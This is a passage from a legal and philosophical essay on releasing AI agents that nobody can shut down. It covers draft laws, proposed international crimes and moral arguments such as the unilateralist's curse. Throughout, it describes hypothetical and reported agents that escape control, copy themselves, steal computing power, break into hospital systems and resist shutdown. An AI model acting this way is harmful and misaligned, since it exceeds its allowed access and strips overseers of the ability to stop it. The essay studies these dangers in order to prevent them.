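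The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, so it is further from becoming law than the other two. It would help the victims of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because they would not have to show that the developer intended it. Its effect on deliberate release would depend on who counts as a developer. If Nora only downloaded a model and gave it a wallet, she might argue that the developer was the company that trained the model.

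A bill in Illinois, SB 3444, would protect developers. The text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) shields them from liability for a "critical harm" if they did not cause it intentionally or recklessly and had published and followed a safety plan. A critical harm means at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. An AI model must have caused it or materially helped to cause it in one of two ways:

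- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- through conduct that had no meaningful human intervention and would have been a crime if a human had done it.

The second of these is usefully worded because it lets a court ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime, even though an agent cannot legally commit one. A legislature could borrow that wording to increase the sentence when a released agent steals or kills.

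The critical harm threshold would be far too high for an offence of release. If Nora's agent took over a hospital's computers and one patient died, the harm would fall well short of it. The shield would not protect Nora, since it covers only people who have trained a very large model. But it might protect the company whose model she used, even if her agent killed hundreds of people.

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and it does not appear to have passed. In July, Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires large AI developers to have yearly independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

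### Ball's case for registration

Ball's fear that a total ban would push self-sovereign agents into crime is based on how they would make money. In Hyperdimensional, he predicts that some will do small online jobs and competition will lower their pay until it barely covers the cost of running them. Such low pay would give them an incentive to commit crimes even without a ban.

Ball wants to register agents instead. An agent working for a person would have an identifier that could be traced to that person, who would be responsible for what the agent did. A self-sovereign agent that broke the law would go on a blacklist that shut it out of legal business. Ball would also restrict self-sovereign agents that obey the law. He doesn't want them to buy up the houses on his street and bulldoze them, so he suggests that only agents with a human responsible for them be allowed to operate construction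 equipment.

Under one version of the register, if enough agents running on a model committed crimes, every self-sovereign agent on that model would lose access to the legal economy. Ball thinks this could give the AI agents that will soon do most AI research a reason to make their successors behave well.

He would also stop people from renting large amounts of computing power anonymously, while letting them speak anonymously online. That rule would be worth having with or without a ban, because it would make a large release harder to carry out and easier to trace.

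Ball's own forecast, however, shows why a register might not work. The threat of losing honest work will not deter an agent much if that work barely pays. A blacklisted agent would also be in the position he fears a ban would create, unable to earn an honest living and free to turn to crime. The police can arrest a human criminal who has lost his job, but there may be nothing more they can do to an agent that nobody can shut down once it has been cut off.

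### The case for a ban

Regulators can allow many risky activities because they can reverse their decisions. If a nuclear power station turns out to be unsafe, they can order its owner to close it. They could not have a self-sovereign agent shut down in this way. A regulator who approved a release would have to be right about everything the agent and its copies might later do, including after they had changed themselves. So registering such agents before release is much less like licensing a reactor than it sounds.

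Casar complained about AI companies setting their own limits based on the risk they are willing to accept, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". His complaint applies even better to someone like Nora. She alone decides how much danger strangers must live with and then gives up the means to correct a mistake, whereas a company still answers to courts and customers after it launches a product.

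Ball's comparison with drugs is a weak argument against a ban on release. Drug laws are hard to enforce because millions of customers keep buying, and their money attracts a new dealer whenever the police arrest an old one. Few people want to release an agent, and those who do may earn nothing from it. A ban on release would also apply to a person before the agent started running, and it need not stop existing agents from registering and doing honest work.

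A law against releasing self-sovereign agents could be useful even if Ball is right that no law will stop the first one, just as arson laws are useful even though people still set fires. Ten released agents would be easier to track and cut off from computing power than ten thousand, and each year of delay would give companies and governments more time to secure their computers.

The main weakness of a ban is that some people would ignore it. It might not deter a fanatic, and an anonymous programmer in a country without such a law would have little to fear. But the people who told Ball about their plans were not hiding, and some of them have money to lose. Their employees, investors and cloud providers would also have a reason to refuse to help once the plan was a crime.

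### A narrow offence

A legislature could ban release without banning any particular level of intelligence. The offence might read:

> A person commits an offence if she starts an AI agent that can obtain computing power for itself and copy itself to other computers, or gives up control of one already running, knowing that neither she nor anyone who has agreed to take charge of it will be able to shut down the agent and all its copies. It is no defence that the agent has caused no harm or that she expected it to cause none.

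The relevant knowledge here is that no one can shut the agent down. Someone who sincerely believes that mathematics cannot hurt anyone may not be reckless, but he still knows he has given up the ability to stop his agent. Paul could not defend himself by citing his hopes for his agent, and the prosecution would not have to determine how dangerous it was. Paul, Irene, Max and Nora would all be guilty at launch.

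The words "gives up control" cover people who launch an agent first and destroy their passwords later, as the founders of Tornado Cash did with their operator key. The requirement that an agent be able to find computing power and copy itself excludes simple blockchain programs that nobody can change. Nora could not defend herself by saying that several cloud companies might be able to stop her agent if they worked together, because the person in charge must have agreed to the job.

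Ten years would be a sensible maximum sentence for the basic offence, the same as for possessing a biological agent without good reason. Max deserves a longer sentence because he told his agent to hack. A minimum of 25 years, as for an atomic bomb, would be far too harsh for releasing an agent that might run out of money within a week.

#### A security researcher

A researcher who builds a self-copying agent and runs it on a closed network is not guilty, because her team can wipe the machines. She needs no permit, and she does not have to convince a jury that her research was genuine, which a law like the one on biological agents might require. She may also publish her code, since publishing it does not start an agent.

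If she tests the agent on the open internet with an off switch that she wrongly believes will work, she is still not guilty, even if she was careless. A legislature could fill this gap with a lesser offence of recklessly losing control. But that offence would reach many more people, including companies whose safety tests go wrong, so it would need a defence for those who took reasonable precautions.

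A harder case is a researcher who releases an agent to hunt down a dangerous one. Somebody tried something like this in 2003 with Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster had used. But Welchia's own traffic clogged networks. The draft would make the researcher guilty if she could not recall her agent, and that seems right. If officials ever needed such an agent, they could ask the legislature for a narrow exception, with somebody in charge of it.

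#### An artist

If one of Ball's artists released a swarm, she would be guilty whatever she wanted to express. She could still publish the code, exhibit a working agent on a closed network, or let it shop online under a budget, as the makers of Random Darknet Shopper did. An equivalent law would not have put Kurtz at risk, because it would not punish people for having unusual materials.

An artist might try to avoid the law by putting a button in a gallery and letting a visitor start the swarm of AI agents. A visitor who thought the button was a joke would lack the knowledge the crime requires, but the artist would still be liable because she used him to start the swarm without his knowing it. If the visitor knew what the button did, he would be guilty and she would be his accomplice.

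#### A company

Under the draft, OpenAI would not have been guilty over the Hugging Face break-in, because it never meant to give up control of its agents. A law on careless testing would still be needed. A company that publishes a model would not be guilty either, even if a customer later used it to build an unstoppable agent, unless the company was deliberately helping that customer.

Conway Research would probably have a defence for Automaton, because it sold the agents their servers through its own cloud and could have cut them off. It would still have to show that it had agreed to take charge and could reach every copy. The makers of Spore.fun would have a much weaker case if their agents could really find computing power and copy themselves, since they reportedly chose to give up the power to stop them.

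A large company might divide the work so that one employee knew the agent could copy itself, another knew it had its own money, and a third knew that nobody had kept the keys. Each of them might know too little to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew when deciding what the bank knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this, so a legislature that wanted to reach companies should write this rule into the offence.

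## Proposals for a crime of endangering humanity

A national ban on releasing unstoppable agents would not stop someone from launching one in a country without such a law. A few philosophers have proposed an international crime of endangering humanity, which could in principle apply to a releaser anywhere. No international court recognises this crime yet. Even if one did, the proposed definitions would probably not cover a person who releases a single self-sovereign agent today.

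The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, set up in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute, is the obvious place to try such a crime. It tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression (a leader's unlawful use of armed force against another state).

### The argument for postericide

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) argues for a new crime she calls postericide. A person commits it by "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

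Humanity is near extinction, as she uses the term, when an "extinction mechanism" is operating, meaning a process that could wipe out humanity if it continues. This does not depend only on how many people are left. Eight billion people would be near extinction if a physics experiment were about to destroy the Earth, while a tiny population might be safe if technology kept it reproducing reliably. In one of her imagined cases, a company cools the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere and then collapses, and the spraying stops so suddenly that temperatures shoot up. Nora's agent poses the opposite problem, because nobody can stop it.

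McKinnon bases her case on the security that people living through near extinction would lose, rather than on how bad total extinction would be. Derek Parfit argued that the step from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone is far worse than the step from peace to the 99% war, partly because of everything future people would have experienced and discovered. McKinnon doubts that international criminal law could extend to the loss of such discoveries.

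Security depends on the future as well as the present, since being safe today is worth little to someone who cannot expect to be safe most days in the future. An extinction mechanism damages both present and future security. It also harms people not yet born, because they will inherit the danger.

McKinnon draws on two theories to explain why international law should respond. Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman think international criminal law exists to protect basic human rights. In their view, outsiders may step in when a state commits or permits widespread violations of its citizens' rights, just as they may when parents mistreat their children. A danger of near extinction makes everybody's rights insecure. Antony Duff thinks a criminal has to answer to a community for a public wrong, as a burglar answers to fellow citizens. McKinnon extends this idea to say that someone who endangers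 humanity answers to all human beings, including future ones.

Larry May's theory is a bigger problem for her proposal. He holds that international crimes target people because they belong to some smaller group, such as a religion, whereas postericide threatens everyone. She rightly rejects that requirement, since it would be strange if an attacker could escape international law by threatening all of humanity instead of one part of it.

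However, her argument from security may support criminalizing more than she proposes, because she accepts that a tyrannical world government could also destroy security everywhere and for generations.

### Guilt without a catastrophe

The words "fit to bring about" make postericide an endangerment offence, like drunk driving. In a drunk driving case, the prosecutor has to show only that the driver had too much alcohol in her blood, not that she was likely to hit anyone that night. Governments set the limit based on how often drivers with different blood alcohol levels kill people. In a postericide trial, the prosecutor would have to show that the defendant's conduct was of a type that creates an extinction mechanism or worsens an existing one.

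McKinnon says that international law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. But Kate Mackintosh, who helped draft a proposed crime of ecocide (the mass destruction of the environment), says in *200 Words to Save the Planet* that other international crimes already punish endangerment. The Rome Statute partly supports her claim. Under the statute, launching an attack knowing that it will do clearly excessive damage to civilians or nature is a war crime, and the wording does not require the damage to occur. But this covers only attackers who know that the damage will follow, not reckless ones who know only that it might.

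Postericide covers both intention and recklessness. McKinnon describes reckless people as aware that the danger they impose is impermissible, which seems harder to meet than the Model Penal Code's test. A zealot who knew that his agent was dangerous but believed he had a right to release it might have a defence.

It is less clear whether the conduct must be systematic, because her summary of the crime includes that word but her full definition does not. She expects that usually only states, multinational companies and other groups could act on this scale, though courts would still convict individuals within them.

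### How likely extinction has to be

McKinnon sets no numerical threshold. She relies on the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that people should ignore exact probabilities, above some minimum, when a case meets three conditions:

- The possible losses are massive.
- The losses are significantly likely, because people understand well how they would happen and the conditions for them are building up.
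- Preventing them would not cost too much.

Climate change fits the second condition well, since scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and can measure their accumulation. AI fits it badly, and in 2017 McKinnon herself listed it among the dangers for which there was much less evidence or reliable theory. The evidence has grown since, and after the break-ins of 2026 nobody can dismiss loss of control as speculation. But an agent that steals computing power is still a long way from one that could kill billions of people, and experts disagree about how the first would lead to the second. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction.

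The comparison with drunk driving is also weakest here, because officials can count road deaths but have no past human extinctions to count. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. A figure like this may be useful to economists, but it would be poor evidence that a particular defendant had put humanity in danger.

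A release easily meets Shue's third condition, because a person gives up almost nothing by not releasing an agent. That is a good reason for a legislature to accept a lower likelihood of disaster when it bans release, but it does not help a prosecutor who has to prove a danger of near extinction.

### Nora and postericide

Nora would probably be acquitted of postericide, because her agent runs on a modest model and has done nothing to suggest that it could threaten the human species.

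A prosecutor might reply that Nora did a dangerous type of thing by releasing an AI agent that nobody can shut down. The weakness of her agent would then not excuse her, just as skill does not excuse a drunk driver. Her lawyers would describe the type as releasing a translation program, which has never endangered humanity. McKinnon leaves open how courts should tell one danger from another. The best solution would be a measurable limit, like the blood alcohol limit for drivers. For example, the law could cover only agents that tests show can help to design a pandemic virus. Nora's agent would not be covered, but someone who later released a stronger model might be guilty as soon as they launched it.

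The mental element is also a problem. Nora may have known that her agent might steal, but not that it might help to end humanity.

If the conduct has to be systematic, a single launch by one person may also fall outside the crime for that reason. McKinnon suggests that conduct this dangerous will very likely be systematic even if one person performs the final act. That might be true of a company's long project, but it is hard to see how it applies to Nora, who downloaded a model and worked alone.

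A thousand people like Nora might together create a danger that none of them creates alone. McKinnon does not blame ordinary people for the greenhouse gases they emit in daily life, and people like Nora might argue that they should not be blamed either. Their argument is weaker because releasing an agent, unlike heating a home, is not a necessity.

### Omnicide and Ord's suggestion

Another proposal would create a crime of omnicide, limited to the intentional destruction of humanity, with its own international convention. The argument for acting soon is that new technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could allow many governments, groups and even individuals, each acting alone, to destroy humanity.

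The proposal treats omnicide as different from genocide and crimes against humanity, and the existing definitions support this. The Genocide Convention protects national, ethnical, racial and religious groups (Minakov 2026, *Rethinking the Protected Object of Genocide*). The killer must intend to destroy such a group "as such", which roughly means because of what group it is. Somebody who wants to kill everyone may not care about groups. Crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population (Rachel Killean, *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*). The Rome Statute also requires a state or organisational policy behind the attack, which a lone killer with an engineered virus would lack.

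The crimes of genocide and crimes against humanity also grew out of different ideas about whom the law should protect. *Reading Lemkin Today* (2025) contrasts Raphael Lemkin, who campaigned for a crime of genocide to protect groups, with Hersch Lauterpacht, who thought the law should protect individuals and preferred the term "crime against humanity". A law on omnicide would protect humanity as a whole, including future generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

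Nora is not guilty of omnicide, because she does not want anyone to die. Nor is Max, who only wants other people's computers. Suppose instead that Nora hated humanity and ordered her agent to kill everyone. In 2023 an anonymous programmer gave an early agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it did little more than search the web for powerful weapons and post on Twitter. If the convention punished attempts, as the Genocide Convention does, Nora might be guilty of attempted omnicide even if her agent were just as ineffective. She would still not be guilty of postericide, because such an agent is not fit to bring about near extinction. A company that recklessly built a system capable of killing everyone could be guilty of postericide but not of attempted omnicide.

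The narrow definition of omnicide would make the crime easier for governments to accept, since hardly any would defend a right to exterminate humanity. But it would also make the crime nearly useless against the artists and believers Dean Ball met, because they don't want to exterminate anybody.

The philosopher Toby Ord goes further in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future. He suggests investigating whether to make it an international crime to impose a risk of human extinction deliberately or recklessly, which would cover careless people as well as murderous ones. The suggestion is one line in a list of more than fifty ideas for policy and research, and it does not define the crime. Read literally, it might cover Nora if her agent added even a tiny risk of extinction, so drafters would have to set a minimum level of risk. They would also face the same problems of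 proof as with postericide.

### Ecocide as a drafting model

The campaign for a crime of ecocide is much further along. In 2021 a panel of international lawyers chaired by Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow published a definition. A person would commit ecocide by acting unlawfully or wantonly while knowing that her acts are substantially likely to cause environmental damage that is severe and either widespread or long-term.

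The drafters reused words that governments had already accepted. "Severe", "widespread" and "long-term" come from the laws of war, although the existing war crime requires all three. "Unlawful" can refer to national law, because international environmental law contains few firm prohibitions. "Wanton" covers acts that are legal but show reckless disregard for damage clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits.

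That balancing test has drawn much of the criticism. A commenter on ICC Forum applies it to NT2, a dam in Laos, and asks whether a court should compare the damage with the country's need for electricity, the survival of the river or the fate of the people the dam displaced. Two prosecutors could reach opposite answers. Killean would at least remove the word "clearly" and suggests banning some kinds of damage outright, such as destroying a unique ecosystem. Christina Voigt, a panel member, has defended the compromise, arguing that a purely ecological definition might have been less likely to be adopted.

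Nora could well be wanton, given how little benefit her agent offers, but she would not be guilty of ecocide. The definition covers the Earth's living things, ice, rock, water and air, as well as outer space, but not a hospital's missing records. Replacing "the environment" with "human survival" would not be enough to convict her either, because prosecutors would still have to prove she knew that a disaster on that scale was substantially likely, which is harder than proving she was reckless about a small risk.

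A crime of endangering humanity could still borrow Killean's recommendation from the debate, which is to combine a general definition with a list of examples, so that people know what the law forbids and courts can still deal with new dangers. The list could include releasing an AI system that nobody can shut down and that is above a stated level of ability. Listing this would settle much of the argument about how to describe Nora's conduct.

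### Why adoption is slow

In 2019, Vanuatu first called for ecocide to become an ICC crime. *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly* (Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) says that Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the change on September 9, 2024. *The ongoing efforts to get ecocide recognized at the International Criminal Court* (Global Voices, 2026) reported in November that the proposal was still pending.

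Two-thirds of the International Criminal Court's 125 members, or 84 states, must approve a new crime, and the amendment then binds only the states that accept it. Mackintosh points out that the crime of aggression took seven years to take effect after governments agreed on its text. Governments are still arguing about when the court can try it. In 2025 the court's Assembly of States Parties set up a subgroup on that question and scheduled a meeting of at most two days in 2027 to review progress.

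In The Brussels Times article *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, Jojo Mehta, who runs Stop Ecocide International, said the campaign had moved at "rocket speed". That is fair by the standards of international law, but most of the progress has been in national law. Her organisation counts twelve countries with a law against ecocide or an equivalent, most recently Mauritius in April 2026. The European Union has also required its members to punish conduct "comparable to ecocide". In December 2025 the International Criminal Court's prosecutors explained how they could pursue environmental damage under the court's four existing crimes.

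Postericide would probably take longer to become law than ecocide. Ecocide has the support of island states that are already losing land to the sea, but no government appears to have sponsored a crime of endangering humanity. Countries with nuclear weapons would also have reason to oppose such a crime, because their leaders might be accused of it for threatening to use those weapons.

### Jurisdiction and states that will not join

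The ICC can generally try a crime only if a citizen of a member state committed it or it took place on a member's territory. The United States, China, India and Russia are not members. The UN Security Council can refer other cases to the court, but all of those countries except India can veto a referral.

Suppose that Nora, an American, launches her agent from Texas and later finds that it has copied itself to servers in Germany. Germany is a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC), but the United States is not. ICC judges have allowed an investigation into the expulsion of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-member, because the crime was completed across the border in Bangladesh, a member. Prosecutors could argue that Nora's crime likewise extended to Germany. But if postericide is complete as soon as she creates the danger, her lawyers could say that the whole crime happened in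 Texas. Leaving harm out of the definition, which makes guilt easier to prove, may therefore make jurisdiction harder to establish.

The ICC also has no police, and Libnanews' *CPI* (2026) explains that the court depends on national authorities to carry out its warrants. Tajikistan, while still a member, twice failed to arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited. Because the ICC tries only human beings, it could not convict a company that released an agent. Prosecutors would need to find an executive who made the decision to release it and understood the danger.

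McKinnon's worry that a new crime might make international criminal law more fragile is much more serious now. On October 9, 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on the entire International Criminal Court. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) lists seven countries that decided in the past year to leave the court, and says some members have proposed limiting its power over citizens of non-members. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) cites an estimate that members could not vote on such limits before December 2027. A government that wants the court to survive has little reason to push before then for a fifth crime that the court's strongest opponents would dislike.

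A separate treaty against release would be more practical. Each member would make release a crime under its own law and have to prosecute suspects or hand them over to a country that would. The 2005 treaty against nuclear terrorism works this way, and the United States, China, Russia and India have all joined it. Prosecutors would not need to prove that the releaser had endangered humanity. A releaser could still move to a country outside the treaty, but she would risk arrest whenever she left that country.

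## Why releasing such an agent could be a grave moral wrong

Someone who releases such an agent may avoid prosecution by choosing the right country, but whether she acted wrongly doesn't depend on where she lives or whether the law had banned the release. Even if her agent never hurts anyone, she has exposed strangers to a danger that they did not agree to and cannot end.

### Risk without consent

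Lack of consent cannot fully explain why releasing such an agent could be wrong. Drivers put pedestrians at some risk without asking their permission, and if it were always wrong to expose people to a risk they had not accepted, most ordinary activities would be wrong.

People put up with driving because of the conditions attached to it. Most of those at risk also benefit from cars, drivers have to pass a test and carry insurance, and a driver who sees a child in the road can brake. The public can also change its mind, for example by closing a street that has become too dangerous. Almost none of this is true of Nora's agent. People on the other side of the world gain little from it, she has no insurance, and she couldn't stop it even if everyone on Earth asked her to.

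So the people at risk could not refuse before the launch, because Nora did not ask them, and they cannot withdraw afterwards. How serious this is depends on the size of the risk, which philosophers measure in different ways.

### Counting expected deaths

Professional risk analysts often multiply the probability of a bad event by a measure of how bad it would be, as *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains. Suppose that a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone alive, or about eight billion people:

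$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000 \text{ expected deaths}$$

On this view, the launch is as bad as an act certain to kill 80,000 people. That figure is an average, since about one such launch in 100,000 would kill everyone and the rest would kill nobody in this way. Counting future generations would make it much larger.

Under this calculation, whether an act is wrong depends on its possible outcomes, regardless of which one occurs. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before an exceptionally heavy load crosses it, although there is a 50% risk of collapse. If the bridge holds, someone who looks only at the result has to conclude that the engineer acted rightly. But the engineer could not have used that standard to decide what to do, because he did not yet know the result. By the same reasoning, if Nora's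 agent runs out of money in a week, launching it was still just as wrong, and she was lucky that it ended that way.

One weakness of this calculation is that, as with postericide, nobody can work out the probability from past cases. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 billion, the expected number of deaths is less than one. The chance for Nora's modest translation agent may well be closer to that figure, in which case the thefts and break-ins it is likely to commit matter more than the risk of extinction. By the same calculation, releasing a model that could help to design a virus is much worse.

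The main objection is that benefits to some people can outweigh the deaths of others. Suppose a government values preventing one death at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use. Then 80,000 deaths cost $800 billion, or $100 for each person alive. If the agent's cheap translations were worth more than $100 to the average person, the launch would count as justified, even if the people who gain were not the ones who bear the risk and nobody had asked those at risk.

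### What each person could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, does not add up gains and losses across people. It holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) explains two restrictions on what counts as a reasonable rejection. An objection to a rule has to be one that a single person could make on her own behalf, so many people's small complaints cannot be added together into a large one. It is also unreasonable to reject a rule because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

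Endörfer illustrates this with the killing of one man, Bob, to spare ten million people some slight discomfort. Added together, the discomforts might outweigh his death. Contractualism forbids the killing because no single person's discomfort is nearly as bad as dying.

Contractualism seems to count against Nora, because allowing release exposes strangers to a risk of death, and a ban would only take away her option of running her agent without an off switch. But contractualists disagree about how heavily a mere risk should count.

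Some contractualists take an *ex ante* view, judging an act before anyone knows who will be harmed and discounting each person's complaint by how unlikely the harm is. A 1 in 100,000 chance of death is roughly an American's risk of dying on the roads in a month, and people accept risks of that size for modest conveniences. An artist who has spent years preparing her swarm might therefore have a stronger complaint against a ban than any one stranger has against the release. The main objection to the *ex ante* view here is that the complaints of eight billion strangers can't be added together, so a risk to all of humanity counts as no worse than the same risk to ten people.

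Contractualists have a good reply, which is that they judge general rules. A rule that lets this artist release a swarm also lets everyone else do it. If a thousand people did, and each release carried a separate 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, each stranger's risk of death would be about 1%. A stranger could reasonably reject a rule that imposes that risk for the sake of somebody else's art.

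Other contractualists prefer an *ex post* version, which gives full weight to the complaint of anyone who will foreseeably be harmed, even if nobody yet knows who that will be. Endörfer discusses a case in which debris sometimes falls from aircraft. Ten million people who never fly live under the flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of being hit over a lifetime, so about ten will be hit. One is Jeb, an Amish farmer, who loses an arm. Since losing an arm is worse than missing a flight, Jeb could reject a rule that permits air travel. Critics object that the *ex post* version would forbid many ordinary activities.

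The *ex post* version also gives an odd result for extinction. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if the chance that at least one person suffers it is close to one. If eight billion people each ran a separate 1 in 100,000 risk of death, about 80,000 of them would almost certainly die, and their complaints would count in full. But if there is a single 1 in 100,000 chance that everyone dies together, the chance that anyone dies is also only 1 in 100,000, so the complaint may be discounted. The *ex post* version therefore works much better for condemning the routine crimes that a large swarm would almost certainly commit, while the expected-harm view better explains what is wrong with gambling on everyone's life at once.

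Compensation might make some risks acceptable. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who thinks people can accept air travel if airlines take proper care and anyone injured has a claim to be compensated. Nora can take no further care once she has launched her agent, and a hospital seeking compensation would probably find that it couldn't identify her or that she couldn't pay. A rich releaser could improve on this by setting aside money for victims, but that wouldn't help if the agent caused human extinction, because there would be no one left to compensate.

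Kumar also allows people to object to a kind of conduct regardless of its consequences. A stranger could object that a rule permitting release would entitle one person to decide, permanently, how much danger everyone lives with. That objection would hold even if the risk were tiny and the agent turned out to be harmless.

### The unilateralist's curse

Many people who might release an agent mean well and have thought about the danger, but they may still decide wrongly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which everyone cares only about the common good and any member can take a step that significantly affects the others. It shows that if each member acts on her own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group. The most optimistic member in effect decides for all of them,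 and she is the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

Suppose that releasing a certain agent is in fact dangerous. Twenty well-meaning people could each do it, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Although each of them would judge correctly 19 times out of 20, at least one of them will probably release the agent. With a hundred such people, the chance of a release is above 99%. The opposite mistake does much less harm, because a person who wrongly thinks a safe agent is dangerous can reconsider and release it later.

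The 64% figure holds only if the twenty people make their mistakes independently. They may read the same newsletters and talk to each other. If they tend to be wrong together, the chance that at least one of them releases the agent is lower, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right.

The EA Forum, a website about doing good effectively, lists three ways to avoid the curse: deciding as a group, discussing the decision with others before acting, and having a norm of deferring to the other members. Even a weak version of group decision-making helps. If nobody in the example launched the agent unless two others also judged it safe, three people would have to be mistaken for a release to happen, and its chance would fall from 64% to about 8%.

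Someone who understands the unilateralist's curse can also correct for it alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that not every agent who can act unilaterally has this flaw. A person who knows that she might be wrong should be more cautious.

Suppose Nora starts out 50% confident that release is safe, and her judgment is right 95% of the time whether or not it is. If she judges it safe, her confidence should rise to 95%. If an equally reliable friend independently judges it dangerous, the two judgments cancel out and her confidence should return to 50%. If a second such friend also independently judges it dangerous, her confidence should fall to 5%.

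A sincere releaser should therefore show the plan to people who understand the subject and are not already on her side. She should also count it as evidence against release if others could have launched a similar agent and decided not to. If most of the people she consults object, she should hold off even if she still thinks they are mistaken, because a releaser who was wrong would think the same. She also may not keep looking for new reviewers until enough of them say yes. She loses little by following these steps, since she can keep running the agent with an off switch while she waits.

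*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has a better record than the theory implies, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Plenty of scientists and reformers did good by going ahead when most people around them disapproved. The objection is persuasive for unpopular books and inventions, which critics can answer or improve on, but much less so for acts that nobody can undo. The EA Forum's examples of the curse include the decision to introduce rabbits to Australia, and Armand-Delille's attempt to get rid of rabbits in France is an equally good example.

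The argument is unlikely to persuade people who don't share its assumptions. An artist who wants the swarm to be dangerous isn't mistaken about safety, and a fanatic may treat every objection as proof that other people are confused.

### Does the agent's own choice lessen the blame?

When Nora's agent steals, she may say that the agent decided to do it. In law, this would be an argument about an intervening act. As a moral excuse, it relies on the responsibility gap.

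Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who has control. If a man burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

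Machines that learn are different because they change their own rules during use. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents could not have expected it. He concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. He argued that the designers meant the weapon to make its own decisions, the officer who sent it into battle could not control those decisions, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's complaint that blaming the officer would mean holding people responsible "for actions over which they had no control".

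Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because somebody has to answer for deaths in war. So his argument does not excuse Nora. If the gap is real, she has knowingly created a situation where her agent can hurt people and nobody will answer for it, which is another reason she should not have launched it.

*The Start Button Problem*, a 2025 paper, argues that there is no responsibility gap in Sparrow's case. The commander could choose whether to activate the weapon, so he had the control that blame requires and can be blamed for what follows. The argument is stronger against someone who releases an agent that no one can shut down, because that person is not fighting a war or following orders.

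But the argument goes too far if it makes people fully responsible for everything that follows from what they start. Parents choose to have children, but nobody blames them for every crime their adult children commit. A person who starts something controls whether it happens, but has much less control over the details.

Nora is fully responsible for the release, since she knew what she was doing and could easily have done otherwise. She is also responsible for the kinds of harm she could foresee, such as theft and break-ins, even if she could not have named the victim. If the agent does something nobody could have imagined, she is still to blame for releasing an agent with no limits and no off switch, but not as if she had chosen that particular harm. Deliberate release therefore leaves little of the gap in responsibility, no more than remains for other reckless acts that turn out worse than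 anyone could have predicted.

Nora's position also differs from those in Matthias's examples because she could have had the same translation agent with an off switch. A company that makes a learning elevator accepts some loss of control because the elevator works better that way, and there may be no safer design that does the job.

Two practical problems with assigning blame remain. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that owners may hide their control of an agent behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks, so that victims cannot find out who is to blame. Krook describes a second problem, that of "many hands", in which many agents produce a result together. If agents from fifty releasers jointly crash a payment system, each releaser contributed to the danger, but it may be impossible to say how much of the damage each one caused.

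The agent's instructions also matter. Paul ordered his agent to obey the law, so when it breaks into a hospital's computers, it does what he tried to prevent. That makes him less blameworthy than Nora, whose agent does what she asked when it steals to stay running. If an agent could ever understand moral reasons and act on them, it might deserve blame too. That would not necessarily reduce Nora's blame, just as a burglar's guilt does not halve the guilt of the man who hired him.

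This excuse is especially hard for the believers Dean Ball met to use, because if an agent is only mathematics, it makes no choices that could take the blame off them.

### Enabling harm and doing it

Many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to enable somebody else to do it. For example, a person who sells a knife to a customer who later stabs a stranger usually deserves much less blame than the customer, because the customer could have decided not to stab anyone.

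It is hard to say whether releasing an AI agent counts as doing harm or only enabling it, because the agent's own actions come between the release and the harm. Suppose a zookeeper opens a tiger's cage and the tiger mauls a visitor. Hardly anyone would say the keeper merely enabled the mauling. A tiger cannot consider whether mauling people is wrong, so its attack does not shield the keeper from blame the way a customer's decision to stab someone shields the person who sold the knife. Releasing an AI agent is close to doing whatever harm it foreseeably does if the agent is like the tiger in this respect, and closer to enabling that harm if the agent is more like the customer.

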